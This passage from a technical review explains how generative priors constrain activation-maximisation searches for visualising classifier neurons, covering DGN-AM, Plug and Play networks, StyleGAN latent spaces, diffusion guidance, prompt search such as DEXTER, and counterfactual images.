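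Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. The first is that activation maximisation has to make up the whole code, whereas in reconstruction the code comes from a real photograph, so its parts already fit together. Each number in a convolutional layer describes a small area, and the search adjusts these areas separately, with nothing to determine whether the picture contains one robin or four. Each number in fc6 depends on the entire picture and can carry information about the number, size and position of objects. The second explanation is that convolutional codes are much longer, which makes them harder to optimise. The experiment did not separate the two explanations, but it does show that a generator can reproduce photographs more accurately and still be a worse prior.

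The fc6 generator could produce a wide range of images. It was trained only on ImageNet, where most photographs show a single object, yet it produced convincing scenes for a network that classifies places. One search for an image that would excite two neurons at once produced a brambling, a small bird, with a gazelle's horns. In control experiments, the generator also produced cut-up objects and false colours for networks trained on such images. One reviewer was concerned that the method might only retrieve training images with small variations. Nguyen and colleagues looked for the closest training photograph of the same class, comparing both pixels and the activations of each CaffeNet layer, and found no sign of copying.

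The method produced poor images of human and animal faces, and its images for a network that classifies human activities in video were less sharp. Quality also fell for GoogLeNet, and fell further for ResNet, whose design is less like CaffeNet's. This could mean that the generator works better for networks similar to the one it inverts, but ResNet and GoogLeNet are also much deeper than CaffeNet, and the gradient may deteriorate through so many layers.

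The most serious weakness was a lack of variety. Nearly every picture for the class "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, was a close-up of one plant with two or three flowers against a green background. These pictures resembled the nine training photographs that activated the neuron most, but photographs of cardoons in general vary much more. Starting the search from different random codes added little variety.

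### Plug and Play Generative Networks

Later in 2016, nearly the same group traced this weakness to the missing distribution over codes. In *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, Nguyen and colleagues treated the search as a way of drawing samples from p(x|y), the distribution of natural images that belong to a class. A standard method for this, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, repeatedly takes the step

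x ← x + (σ²/2) ∇log p(x|y) + random noise of standard deviation σ.

The full algorithm then compares the probabilities of the old and new images and sometimes rejects the step. A denoising autoencoder can't supply those probabilities, so the researchers accepted every step, an approximation that improves as the steps get smaller. By Bayes' rule, the gradient splits into a prior term, which favours natural images in general, and a condition term, which favours the chosen class. They gave each its own multiplier:

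x ← x + ε₁ ∇log p(x) + ε₂ ∇log p(y|x) + N(0, ε₃²).

The noise, drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation ε₃, lets the search move from one suitable image to another. In the original algorithm, ε₁ and ε₂ both equal ε₃²/2. Choosing the three values independently gave better images, but they are no longer samples from p(x|y).

Earlier methods are special cases of this rule. With (ε₁, ε₂, ε₃) = (0, 1, 0), it is plain activation maximisation. With (λ, 1, 0) and a Gaussian prior, it becomes

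x ← (1 − λ)x + ∇log p(y|x),

which is the old norm penalty. DGN-AM applies the same rule to codes instead of pixels. (The 2019 survey lists the condition first, so plain activation maximisation appears there as (1, 0, 0).)

The condition term also suggests why Simonyan and colleagues got poorer pictures when they maximised a class's probability directly. If lᵢ is the output for class i before the softmax and sᵢ its probability, then

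∇sᵢ = sᵢ (∇lᵢ − Σ sⱼ∇lⱼ).

At the start of a search, the probability sᵢ may be only 0.001, which makes the gradient a thousand times smaller. Taking the logarithm of sᵢ removes this factor. Nguyen and colleagues think the small factor may explain the earlier failure, and they report that using the logarithm worked well.

The paper's four versions differ mainly in where the prior term comes from. The multipliers below follow the paper's convention. When an autoencoder provides the prior, ε₁ multiplies its correction, R(x) − x.

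| Method | What the search changes | Source of the prior term | (ε₁, ε₂, ε₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGN-AM, original | fc6 code | Gaussian around zero | (λ, 1, 0) |
| DGN-AM, rerun for comparison | fc6 code | none | (0, 1, 10⁻¹⁷) |
| PPGN-x | pixels | denoising autoencoder for images | (1, 10⁵, 25.6) |
| PPGN-h | fc6 code | denoising autoencoder for codes | (10⁻⁵, 1, 10⁻⁵) |
| Joint PPGN-h | fc6 code | generator and classifier, trained with noise | (10⁻⁵, 1, same noise as in training) |
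| Noiseless joint PPGN-h | fc6 code | generator and classifier, trained without noise | (10⁻⁵, 1, 10⁻¹⁷) |

PPGN-x searched raw pixels. Its images grew blurrier as the search went on and changed only slightly over hundreds of steps. PPGN-h searched fc6 codes instead, using a separate denoising autoencoder that compressed each code from 4,096 numbers to 500. It searched faster than PPGN-x, but its images were about as good and as uniform as DGN-AM's. The researchers suspected that the small autoencoder had not learned the distribution of codes well.

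The joint version gets its prior from networks that were already there. It draws the picture G(z), passes it back through the classifier's first six layers, E, and compares the resulting code with the one it started from. The prior term is then

ε₁ (E(G(z)) − z).

The term is zero if the classifier computes z as the code for the picture generated from z. If the numbers in z are incompatible, the picture usually has a different code, and the term moves z towards that code. The term therefore restricts combinations of numbers, which clipping could not do. Training added noise to the pixels, to fc6 and to an intermediate layer. The resulting search produced better pictures than PPGN-h and moved between them much faster.

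Removing the noise and one of the four losses from training improved the images further, though the search moved slightly more slowly. According to Nguyen and colleagues, this noiseless version differs from their rerun of DGN-AM only in having the learned prior term, so comparing the two is a fairly direct test of that term. The rerun kept returning to the same image, while the noiseless version produced a wide range. For "volcano", ten runs of 200 steps gave 2,000 images. Nguyen and colleagues discarded those with a class probability below 0.97 and displayed 400 of the rest. Some volcanoes were erupting and others dormant, with forest, scree or glaciers below and skies from midday blue to black. For a hidden neuron previously identified as a face detector, the same method produced human faces, dog faces and house windows that only faintly resembled a face.

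The generated images were still less recognisable and less varied than photographs. A separate classifier, Google's Inception network, assigned 59.6% of them to the intended class, against 76.1% of real images. The average similarity between two images of the same class was 0.23 for generated images and 0.10 for photographs, where lower means more varied. Nguyen and colleagues give no such figures for DGN-AM, so the claim that the new prior restored diversity rests on comparing pictures by eye. They also note that long runs at a constant step size made DGN-AM look slightly worse than with its original, carefully tuned settings. The difference in variety is still hard to attribute to tuning, because the 2016 pictures were just as uniform.

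The method may not work for the reason the theory gives. The relation between an autoencoder's correction and the score function holds for autoencoders trained with noise, and the best version was trained without it. The noise in its search, 10⁻¹⁷, is too small to change a number near 1 in single-precision arithmetic, so in practice this version is an optimiser with a good penalty. The variety probably comes from the prior term, which keeps the code moving through natural images instead of letting it settle on the one that produces the strongest activation.

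Nguyen and colleagues also replaced the classifier with a captioning network and searched for images that would lead it to produce a given sentence. This worked for "a red car" and "a pile of oranges", but failed to produce good images of people or giraffes. They point out that neither is a category in the generator's training set. Missing categories can't be the whole explanation, because "woman" is not a category either and gave reasonable pictures, and the generator drew alleys and hotel rooms without having trained on those categories. Some results were fooling images, unrecognisable to people but a good match for the caption. The researchers suggest that the captioning network was easy to fool, that the gradients from 10 to 15 words might conflict, and that the chain of networks might be too deep. A failed picture of a giraffe could therefore result from the generator's range, the objective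 or the search.

Both methods are now mainly of historical interest. Adversarial networks such as StyleGAN soon produced sharper images at higher resolution, and diffusion models have since replaced them as the usual prior. Guidance in a diffusion model still uses the same form of update, adding the gradient of an objective to a prior term.

### Probable codes and typical codes

Most adversarial and variational models draw codes from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. Penalising a code by its negative log density under this distribution gives, up to a constant, another norm penalty, ‖z‖²/2. This penalty is lowest at the origin, where the density is highest, but random sampling almost never produces codes near there, as with the Gaussian prior over pixels.

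Take 512 dimensions, the size of the code in StyleGAN. The density is highest at zero and falls off as exp(−r²/2) at distance r. But the volume available at distance r grows as r⁵¹¹, so the distribution of lengths is proportional to

r⁵¹¹ exp(−r²/2).

For a code drawn from a 512-dimensional standard Gaussian, the density of the length r peaks where the derivative of its logarithm is zero. This gives 511/r = r, so the most likely length is √511 ≈ 22.6. Lengths have a standard deviation of only about 0.7. The Gaussian's density at the origin is e²⁵⁶, or about 10¹¹¹, times its density at a typical code, yet the chance of drawing a code at most half the typical length is below 1 in 10⁷⁰. *StressDream* (2026) explains this as the difference between probability density and probability mass. In d dimensions, the average length is slightly below √d, and the shell containing most codes stays about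 equally thick as d grows, as *Aligning Latent Geometry for Spherical Flow Matching in Image Generation* (2026) derives. *Improving the Generation of VAEs with High Dimensional Latent Spaces* (2025) discusses the same effect in variational autoencoders.

A generator trained on such codes has almost never received one near zero, yet a norm penalty pulls every code towards zero. If the objective were flat, repeated steps z ← (1 − η)z would shrink the code to nothing. With a real objective, the code stops where the penalty balances the pull of the activation, which need not be at the typical length of 22.6. The penalty helps when a code is longer than typical, because it brings the code back towards the shell, and does harm when the code is already shorter. Codes from fc6 are not Gaussian, so these figures don't apply to DGN-AM, but its penalty also favours zero, a code in which no fc6 neuron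 is active.

Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020), in *PULSE*, ran into this problem while sharpening blurry photographs of faces. Their method searches StyleGAN's codes for a detailed face that matches the blurry one when shrunk. The objective is a match between pictures, but the search works in the same way as activation maximisation. They call the shell a "soap bubble" and confine the search to its surface, making the length of the code a hard constraint. A softer option is to penalise unlikely lengths instead of long ones, using

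r²/2 − 511 ln r,

which is lowest at r = 22.6. *Norm-guided latent space exploration for text-to-image generation* (2023) uses the same distribution of lengths as a prior for the noise from which Stable Diffusion starts. That noise has 16,384 numbers, so its typical length is 128, and the paper's example pictures get worse as the length moves away from this value.

Random noise can also keep a code in the shell. In the Langevin update with a Gaussian prior and no condition, each step shrinks the code slightly and then adds noise in all 512 dimensions, which lengthens it again. The two effects balance at a length close to 22.6. Without the noise, the code would only shrink, so a search that reduces the noise almost to zero, as the best Plug and Play version does, depends entirely on its learned prior to keep the code in the shell.

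Staying on the sphere does not ensure realistic outputs, although Menon and colleagues say it does. *Differentiable Gaussianization Layers for Inverse Problems Regularized by Deep Generative Models* (2021) points out that having roughly the right length is necessary for a code to be typical, but not sufficient. For example, a code of 512 numbers with 22.6 in the first position and zeros everywhere else lies on the sphere, but a random code of that size rarely contains a number larger than 4. If concentrating the code in a few unusual directions increases activation, the sphere constraint does not prevent an optimiser from doing so.

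### How a longer code loosens the constraint

StyleGAN shows how quickly the hard constraint can weaken. It rescales a 512-number code z to a fixed length, then passes it through a small mapping network to get a second list of 512 numbers, the style code w. In the version that makes 1,024 by 1,024 pixel images, 18 of the generator's layers take a style code as input, and all normally receive the same w. Editing a photograph requires a code that reproduces it, but researchers found that many photographs have no such w.

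In *Image2StyleGAN*, Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019) took a generator trained only on human faces and searched for style codes that reproduced 25 pictures of faces, cats, dogs, cars and paintings. When all 18 layers shared one code of 512 values, the results were poor even for faces. Letting the search choose a different code for each layer raised the number of free values to 18 × 512 = 9,216. In this extended latent space, W+, the generator reproduced the faces well and the other pictures slightly less accurately.

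The codes for these other pictures were farther than those for faces from the average style code, where the search began. The distance was about 31 for faces, 71 for cats, 75 for dogs, 83 for cars and 104 for paintings. When Abdal and colleagues blended the codes of two pictures from different non-face categories, outlines of human faces appeared in the images in between. They conjecture that the early layers still form something like a face, and the later layers paint over it. They also removed the nose from a portrait before searching for its code, and the generator reproduced the portrait without adding a nose. A search in W+ can therefore make this generator produce incomplete faces and images that are not faces.

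These experiments show that a generator can produce images unlike those it was trained on. A search that maximised a "car" neuron through this face generator might therefore find a car, though its shape might be partly based on a face. The experiments don't show that W+ contains the noise-like images that fool classifiers, because none of the searches maximised an activation and all the target pictures were recognisable.

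In *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation*, Tov, Alaluf and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways to leave the region where StyleGAN was trained. The 18 style codes can differ from each other, and each one can lie outside the set that the mapping network produces. Both help the generator reproduce a given photograph more accurately, but they make the picture less realistic and more likely to degrade when edited. In one example, they generated a car from an ordinary w and then found an extended code that gave nearly the same picture. The same edits produced plausible cars from the first code and warped ones from the second. Wulff and Torralba (2020), in *Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space*, likewise found that codes for pictures unlike the training data were unstable, so that small changes distorted the image badly. This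 matters for activation maximisation because each step of the search is a small change to the code.

A soft constraint can recover some of what is lost with the longer code, if it measures distance in suitable coordinates. Style codes have a skewed distribution, so the length of w is a poor guide to how unusual it is. In *Improved StyleGAN Embedding*, Zhu, Abdal and colleagues (2020) undid the last nonlinear operation of the mapping network and rescaled the result so that every direction had the same variance. In these coordinates the codes looked roughly Gaussian, although formal tests rejected an exact fit. When they drew codes from this Gaussian approximation, the resulting images had a Fréchet inception distance of 3.28, close to StyleGAN2's own 2.81. This distance measures the statistical difference between generated images and photographs, so lower is better. A Gaussian fitted directly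 to w gave 76.63.

Zhu and colleagues then added a penalty, λ‖v‖², to the search in W+, where v is the extended code in the new coordinates. Without the penalty, ‖v‖² kept growing as the search moved into untrained regions, while the reproduction of the photograph barely improved. With it, ‖v‖² stayed low with almost no loss of accuracy. A search for high activation could well move into untrained regions too, since it has no photograph to match. Zhu and colleagues preferred this soft penalty to the sphere in *PULSE*, which in their view leaves out many good codes and usually reproduces photographs less accurately.

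The objection to norm penalties applies here too, since v = 0 is the average code but a very untypical one. The penalty works because unpenalised codes are much longer than the typical length of about √9,216 = 96, so shortening them is an improvement. Length alone doesn't show whether the codes for different layers belong together. Eighteen copies of one typical code have a combined length of about 96, but so do 18 unrelated typical codes, which StyleGAN would not normally receive together. Tov and colleagues therefore trained their encoder to produce one style code plus a small offset for each layer, and used a discriminator to keep each resulting code close to those of the mapping network. This made edits more realistic, with a small loss of accuracy.

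Researchers have loosened the generator's constraint further to reproduce photographs exactly. StyleGAN also takes random noise at every layer, which it uses for fine detail. *Image2StyleGAN++* (2019) optimises this noise after the style codes, which restores high-frequency detail that the codes can't reproduce. At the highest resolution, the noise has one value for every pixel, so an activation search that could change it would regain some of the freedom that leads to static. Other methods adjust the generator's weights. *Robust GAN inversion* (2023) notes that this can make the generator's images less realistic unless strong additional penalties limit how far the weights move. Once the weights can change, the generator's range is no longer fixed, and only soft penalties keep the search near natural images.

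## How are diffusion models used as the constraint?

An optimiser can change a diffusion model's denoising steps, its starting noise or, in most current models, its text prompt. Changing the denoising steps is closest to the Plug and Play update. Searching for a starting noise or a prompt changes only the sampler's input, as the latent-space methods did with a generator.

### Guiding the denoising steps

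To generate an image of class y, the sampler needs the score function for noisy images x̃ of that class at each noise level σ. It splits into a prior term and a condition term, as in Plug and Play:

∇log p_σ(x̃|y) = ∇log p_σ(x̃) + ∇log p_σ(y|x̃).

The diffusion model provides the prior term. The condition term, or guidance, depends on how likely the clean image behind x̃ is to belong to the class. An ordinary classifier can't provide this term because it was trained on clean photographs, and x̃ looks like static early in sampling. On such inputs, the classifier's gradient may be no more meaningful than the gradients that lead to fooling images. Developers can train another classifier on noisy images, but this helps little in studying the original network, because the pictures would then reflect the new classifier.

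Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the target network a prediction of the clean image. Their method, EnergyDPS, adapts a technique called diffusion posterior sampling. At step i the sampler has a noisy image xᵢ, which consists of a clean image multiplied by √ᾱᵢ plus noise of variance 1 − ᾱᵢ. The estimate of the clean image is

x̂₀ = (xᵢ + (1 − ᾱᵢ) u(xᵢ)) / √ᾱᵢ,

where u is the model's estimate of the score function. Apart from the scaling, this is the same relation between denoising and the score function as before. The update is then

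xᵢ₋₁ = (ordinary denoising step from xᵢ) + ζᵢ β ∇a(x̂₀),

where ζᵢ is a step size and β is again the weight of the activation. The gradient is with respect to xᵢ, so it has to pass back through the denoiser.

The backward pass probably removes much of the static, because it suppresses nearly the same patterns in the gradient as the denoiser suppresses in the image. Suppose the strength of some fine pattern varies across photographs with a standard deviation of 0.01. At noise level σ, the best linear denoiser keeps a fraction 0.01²/(0.01² + σ²) of the pattern, which is 0.04% at σ = 0.5 but half at σ = 0.01. So the gradient is well filtered while the layout forms, but much less in the last steps.

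Using x̂₀ is still an approximation, because x̂₀ is an average of the possible clean images. If a noisy image is equally likely to come from a black disc on white or a white disc on black, the average is plain grey. A neuron that detects both kinds of disc would respond to either image but not to the grey one. Exact guidance would average exp(βa) over the possible clean images and then take the logarithm. Zhou and colleagues prove that their sampler targets the right distribution under conditions they describe as mild, but the approximation is likely to be poor early in sampling, when the possible images differ most.

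Guidance is a soft constraint. With β = 0 the sampler produces ordinary images, and a larger β raises the activation but allows less probable images. Each picture requires a full run of the sampler, with a backward pass through the denoiser and the target network at every step. This is slower and needs more memory than optimising an image directly, and a second picture takes as much computation as the first.

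### Searching for the starting noise

Some samplers add no fresh noise after the start. The best known, DDIM, estimates the clean image at each step, then adds back the noise that the network predicted, at a slightly lower level than before. The finished image is therefore a fixed function of the starting noise, so a search can pass the gradient of the objective back through all the steps and adjust that noise. The target network only receives finished images, which avoids the problem of noisy inputs.

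This is a weaker constraint than searching a generator's range. With many small steps, a deterministic sampler is very nearly reversible, so almost any image has some starting noise that leads to it. In a two-stage model such as Stable Diffusion, the decoder still limits which images are possible, but the diffusion model rules out very little. It only makes natural images correspond to typical noise and unnatural ones to untypical noise. A search that ignores how typical the noise is can therefore end up at unnatural images, although it may stop at a good one first.

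Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, search for the starting noise and the text input together. Stable Diffusion normally makes two noise predictions at each step, one with the prompt C and one with an empty prompt ∅, and exaggerates the difference between them:

ε = ε(∅) + w(ε(C) − ε(∅)), with w > 1.

DiG-IN optimises a separate prompt encoding C and empty-prompt encoding ∅ for each denoising step. In the first versions of Stable Diffusion, each encoding has 77 × 768 = 59,136 numbers. If the search could change all of them, the two encodings over 20 steps would give it about 2.4 million free values, three times the number of colour values in a 512 by 512 picture. As with StyleGAN's extended codes, this flexibility weakens the constraint.

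The search also takes a lot of computation. Every update runs the whole sampler forwards and backwards, and the intermediate results do not fit in a graphics card's memory, so the program discards many of them and recomputes them when needed.

Despite the loose constraint, the method found errors that also occur with real photographs. Augustin and colleagues searched for images that one classifier assigned confidently to a class and another did not. The first classifier was a version of CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, which classifies a picture by comparing it with the class names. The second was ConvNeXt, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The search produced images of waffles that CLIP classified as "waffle iron", stone bridges that it classified as "steel arch bridge", and a spoon on a wooden table that it classified as "wooden spoon". Augustin and colleagues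 then found similar photographs in LAION-5B, a large collection of images from the web, and CLIP made the same mistakes on them. It also misclassified 14% of ImageNet's validation photographs of viaducts as steel arch bridges.

The same team visualised four neurons that all respond to some kind of water, and each responded strongly only to the images made for it. For each neuron, a vision-language model listed the objects in the training images that activated it most, and the search started from a prompt naming one of those objects. The resulting images therefore probably stayed fairly close to what the training images already suggested.

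### Searching for a prompt

Another approach is to leave the noise random and optimise only the text. Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, look for a prompt t that maximises

average of a(G(z, t)) over random starting noise z,

where G is the complete text-to-image model. Their method, DiffExplainer, uses a "soft prompt". In its simplest form, this is a single vector in the place of a word, and it need not correspond to any word in the vocabulary. Fixed words such as "the shape of" can come before it. Each update uses new noise, because a prompt optimised for one starting noise tends to work only with that noise. To make the updates affordable, Pennisi and colleagues use a fast variant of the diffusion model that needs fewer than ten steps.

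Optimising a single word vector in the text input constrains the result much more tightly than searching over noise. Every image is an ordinary sample from the model for some text input, and one vector can hardly encode the precise pixel pattern that would fool a classifier from every starting point. The vector can still lie far from that of any real word, where the model's output may be strange.

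Pennisi and colleagues optimised images for CaffeNet, the classifier that DGN-AM was built around. The class "bee" gave flowers, "flagpole" gave the American flag, and "dog sled" gave dogs, snow and trees, with no sled. DGN-AM had produced images of the objects themselves. Pennisi and colleagues argue that its generator could only reproduce its training data and so hid the classifier's reliance on context. But a high "bee" output for a picture of flowers shows only that flowers are enough to produce one. A flower with a bee on it might produce a higher output that the search never found. They acknowledge that their search is unstable, and that from some starting points it gets stuck and gives unclear images.

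Pennisi and colleagues also tested DiffExplainer against Salient ImageNet, a dataset in which people labelled the five most important features of each class as "core" (part of the object) or "spurious". The features belong to Robust ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier trained to resist adversarial changes. For each feature, DiffExplainer searched for a prompt that raised both the feature and the class output, then generated ten images. A segmentation model measured how much of each image the object occupied, and the feature was classed as spurious if the share was small. Agreement with the human labels was above 80% for animal classes whose features were all core or all spurious. For classes with a mixture it was about 50%, no better than guessing, since half the features in these classes were spurious. Pennisi and colleagues attribute this result to the labels. Another possible reason is that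 every search for a class also maximised the same class output, which could make the images for its five features too similar.

Prompts have a more basic limitation, which Zhou and colleagues call an information bottleneck. Let q* be the distribution proportional to p(x) exp(βa(x)), with average activation m, and let q be the distribution of images from some prompt, with average activation at least m. Substituting the formula for q* into the divergences gives

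KL(q ‖ p) − KL(q* ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ q*) + β(average of a under q − m).

Neither term on the right can be negative, so the prompt's images are further from natural images than they need to be, by at least the divergence between q and q*. If a neuron detects a texture that no prompt describes well, this divergence may be large for every prompt.

Zhou and colleagues compared guidance with prompt search on 100 features of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. They obtained the features with a variant of a sparse autoencoder, a network that expresses a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active for any one image. They tuned EnergyDPS, DiffExplainer and MACO (the Fourier method that fixes the strength of every wave) to reach similar activations, then showed the pictures without naming the methods. Four people rated how clearly each set of four pictures conveyed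 a shared concept, from 1 to 4. EnergyDPS averaged 2.92, DiffExplainer 1.95 and MACO 1.92. Two language models also ranked EnergyDPS first. These results support using guidance for internal features, but there were few human raters, and a clear concept isn't necessarily the one that the feature detects.

Another of their experiments shows how much a text objective can alter a picture. They guided the sampler with both a DINOv3 feature and a CLIP score for how well the image matched a fixed phrase. As they gave the phrase more weight, the CLIP score rose from 4 to 41 and the content of the pictures changed greatly, but the feature's activation stayed between 16 and 18. Many different pictures can activate the feature about equally, so the text can determine which of them appears.

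### DEXTER: optimising actual words

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the soft prompt with real words, which people can read. It starts from a sentence with blanks, such as "a picture of a ___ with ___ and ___", and fills in the blanks as follows.

1. The program puts one adjustable vector of 768 numbers in front of the sentence. This is the only thing that the search changes.
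2. BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, gives each of the 30,522 entries in its vocabulary a value for every blank.
3. The program adds random noise to these values and picks the entry with the highest total. A choice of this kind has no useful gradient, so the backward pass treats it as a softmax, a smooth version of the same choice. This device is called the Gumbel-softmax.
4. A fixed table translates the chosen word into the vocabulary of CLIP's text encoder, which Stable Diffusion uses. A word missing from the table becomes a vector of zeros and contributes nothing, so the search tends to avoid it.
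5. Stable Diffusion generates a picture in four steps, and the target network classifies it.

For a class with probability n the loss is −log n, and for an internal feature with activation n it is −n. The gradient travels back through all five stages to the adjustable vector. In early experiments it was too weak by then to be of much use, so Carnemolla and colleagues added an auxiliary loss. For each blank, the program remembers the word with the best record so far, yᵢ, judged by the average loss over every time the search has used it. Averaging prevents one lucky picture from deciding the matter. If sᵢ(yᵢ) is the probability that BERT now gives the remembered word, the total loss is

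activation loss − Σ log sᵢ(yᵢ).

The second term pulls BERT towards the remembered words without passing through the diffusion model at all.

To test the prompts, the researchers generated 100 images from each and counted how many of them Robust ResNet-50 assigned to the intended class. They used 30 classes from Salient ImageNet, 15 with only spurious main features and 15 with only core ones. The table gives the average counts and standard deviations.

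| Prompt | Spurious classes | Core classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEXTER | 63.0 ± 31.2 | 87.9 ± 15.1 | 75.4 ± 23.2 |
| Class name alone | 43.1 ± 38.9 | 86.4 ± 23.8 | 64.7 ± 31.3 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41.2 ± 40.8 | 78.5 ± 34.0 | 59.9 ± 37.4 |
| Caption from DiffExplainer | 33.2 ± 41.1 | 47.7 ± 44.8 | 39.8 ± 42.9 |

Nearly all of DEXTER's advantage over the class name comes from the classes with spurious features. For a lion or a tiger, the name alone gave 100 correct pictures out of 100, while for "puck" it gave none. The classifier may not be responsible for such failures, since Stable Diffusion may have drawn the wrong thing. The comparison also disadvantages DiffExplainer, because the test used captions in words instead of the vectors DiffExplainer had optimised. The counts only show how often the class came first, so they don't measure how strongly the classifier responded.

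The auxiliary loss matters more than any other part of DEXTER tested in the ablation. Prompts with several words averaged 75.4 successful pictures out of 100 with it and 11.8 without it. Single-word prompts averaged 43.9 with it and 23.7 without it. Since the auxiliary loss requires only a record of which words have worked, DEXTER may depend more on trying words and keeping the good ones than on the gradient through the diffusion model. The ablation can't show whether this is true, because it did not include the auxiliary loss on its own.

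DEXTER can also write a report on a class. A vision-language model captions the generated pictures, and a language model summarises the captions and assesses whether the class seems biased. To check the reports, Carnemolla and colleagues added visual details from them to the class name, as in "a picture of a puck with ice hockey gameplay and player confrontations". The average count rose from 64.7 to 81.1, with 20 classes improving and three getting worse. The optimised prompts averaged 75.4, so the search had not found the best wording. The details help Stable Diffusion produce pictures that the classifier recognises, but this may be partly because they make clear which object to draw.

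For "dog sled", DEXTER visualised the five most important features in Robust ResNet-50's second-to-last layer. Salient ImageNet labels all five as spurious, and none of the explanations included a sled. DiffExplainer's pictures without sleds came from CaffeNet's class output, so two methods found a similar reliance on context in two classifiers. But the prompt "a picture of a dogsled" also gave 98 correct classifications out of 100. Such pictures would normally contain dogs, snow and a sled, so neither result shows how the classifier would respond to a sled on its own.

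In a user study, 100 people recruited online compared generated pictures with photographs on which a heatmap marked the area that mattered most to the feature. They more often judged DEXTER's pictures to be similar in meaning or context, and DiffExplainer's to be similar in shape, colour or texture. They chose "none" less often for DEXTER. The difference between the methods was statistically significant (p = 0.032). One would expect this difference from the constraints, since words name objects and scenes more easily than they specify textures. But the heatmaps also come from an explanation method, so the study measured agreement between two methods, not the accuracy of either.

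A search takes about ten minutes per class on H100 graphics cards, even with a four-step sampler. Once the search has found the words, generating 100 new pictures and the report takes about 15 seconds. Unlike guidance, prompt search therefore needs a lot of compute at first but little for each picture afterwards.

### Counterfactual images

The methods so far look for an image that excites a neuron or a class as much as possible. A counterfactual image starts from a particular photograph and makes the smallest realistic change that would alter the classifier's decision. A simple version in a generator's latent space first finds a code z₀ that reproduces the photograph, then minimises

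−log p(y|G(z)) + λ‖z − z₀‖²,

where y is the new class. The same objective applied to pixels would usually produce an adversarial example. The generator makes such invisible changes harder to produce, so the search has to alter something that people can see.

StylEx (Lang et al., 2021) is a latent-space method of this type. It trains a StyleGAN generator with the classifier's output as an extra input, so that the style code includes details that matter to the classifier. It then changes individual numbers in the code and keeps those that affect the classifier's decision most. For a classifier of cats and dogs, one such number might control ear shape. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) points out that methods based on adversarial networks suit classifiers of a single concept, such as age in a portrait. It uses a text-to-image diffusion model and a hierarchy of concepts from a vision-language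 model to explain classifiers of whole scenes too, such as modern and traditional architecture.

DiG-IN can make counterfactuals for any classifier of natural images without training a new generator. Augustin and colleagues first find the starting noise and the empty-prompt encodings that reproduce the photograph from a caption, such as "an image of a dog at the beach". They then replace "dog" with "cat" and carry over the model's attention maps, which record which part of the picture each word affects. This keeps the layout. Finally, they optimise the noise and the text inputs to maximise

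log p(y|x) − d(x, x₀),

where x₀ is the photograph and d measures changes to the background, both in pixels and in the autoencoder's code. The distance leaves out the object itself, because turning a large dog into a cat requires more change than turning a small one. The result is therefore not strictly the smallest change. Replacing the word also brings in Stable Diffusion's idea of a cat before the search consults the classifier, which might have changed its decision after a slight change to the ears.

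In a user study, people judged 76.0% of DiG-IN's images realistic, against 40.4% for DVCE, an earlier diffusion method. They preferred the DiG-IN image in 59.5% of comparisons and the DVCE image in 18.1%. For viaducts that CLIP had misclassified as steel arch bridges, the counterfactuals mainly changed the shape of the arch, which suggests that CLIP relied on that shape to tell the two apart.

One variant preserves the object and lets the background change, to find out what a single neuron contributes. One neuron that matters for the class "fiddler crab" responds to sand. Raising its activation made the sand more prominent and lowering it removed the sand. The crab hardly changed, but the classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" changed dramatically. In another test, changing the water around a fireboat made the classifier label the image "great white shark", though the boat was still visible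 and nothing looked like a shark. These examples are stronger evidence that the classifier relies on context than a picture without a sled, because the object stays nearly the same while the background and the decision change.

### Visualising a diffusion model's own features

A diffusion model can also be the network whose features are visualised. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) adapt activation maximisation to features inside Stable Diffusion 1.5 and call the method latent visualisation by optimisation. The search adjusts the autoencoder's latent code to maximise one feature in the network that denoises such codes.

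The same feature can behave differently at different noise levels, so the researchers first measure when it is most active on the training images. They choose up to three of these levels and run a separate search for each. The denoiser expects a noisy code, so the program can add the right amount of noise before every pass:

z_noisy = √ᾱₜ z + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε,

with new random ε each time. In practice this improved some pictures and spoiled others, and the researchers kept whichever version looked better. Two penalties discourage codes that the decoder has rarely received. One acts on numbers outside the range from −3 to 3, and the other keeps the code's mean near 0 and its standard deviation near 1.

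Even with these rules, every search that began from random noise ended in high-frequency noise, for all the features tested. The searches worked only when they began from a picture that the diffusion model had generated while the researchers artificially amplified the feature, a technique called steering. The learned prior therefore provides the starting point, and simple penalties constrain the search from there. Each search of 100 updates takes only about a minute on an A100 graphics card, because each update uses one noise level instead of the whole sampler.

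Szokalski and Modrzejewski compared the layer's raw channels with features from a sparse autoencoder. One raw channel gave a mixture of eyes, noses, paws and feathers. The sparse features gave more coherent pictures, such as human figures, roses and cables. One of them, feature 9984, produced strokes running from the top left to the bottom right at every noise level. Its dataset examples shared this diagonal composition but no object or texture, and the diagonal would have been hard to notice without the optimised pictures. The steered starting images had no consistent diagonal, so the search must have added it.

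The activations are less reassuring, since feature 9984 reached 10.6 when its maximum in normal use is about 3 to 4. The researchers treat a similar excess in the raw channels as a sign that the search found adversarial images, yet they accept the sparse feature's pictures as meaningful. The pictures' agreement with the dataset examples is a good reason to accept them, but that agreement was not always independent of the tuning. Feature 14 looked like a muddy crowd under weak regularisation and like cables under stronger regularisation, and the researchers preferred the cables partly because they matched the dataset examples. The study covered one layer of one model, and the researchers judged the pictures by eye.

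## Can the search find what neurons in a brain respond to?

Nearly all the searches described so far use backpropagation through the target network. This is impossible with a brain because nobody knows the connections and weights needed to compute the gradient, as Xiao and Kreiman (2019) point out in *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli*. An experimenter can only show an animal an image and count how often a neuron fires.

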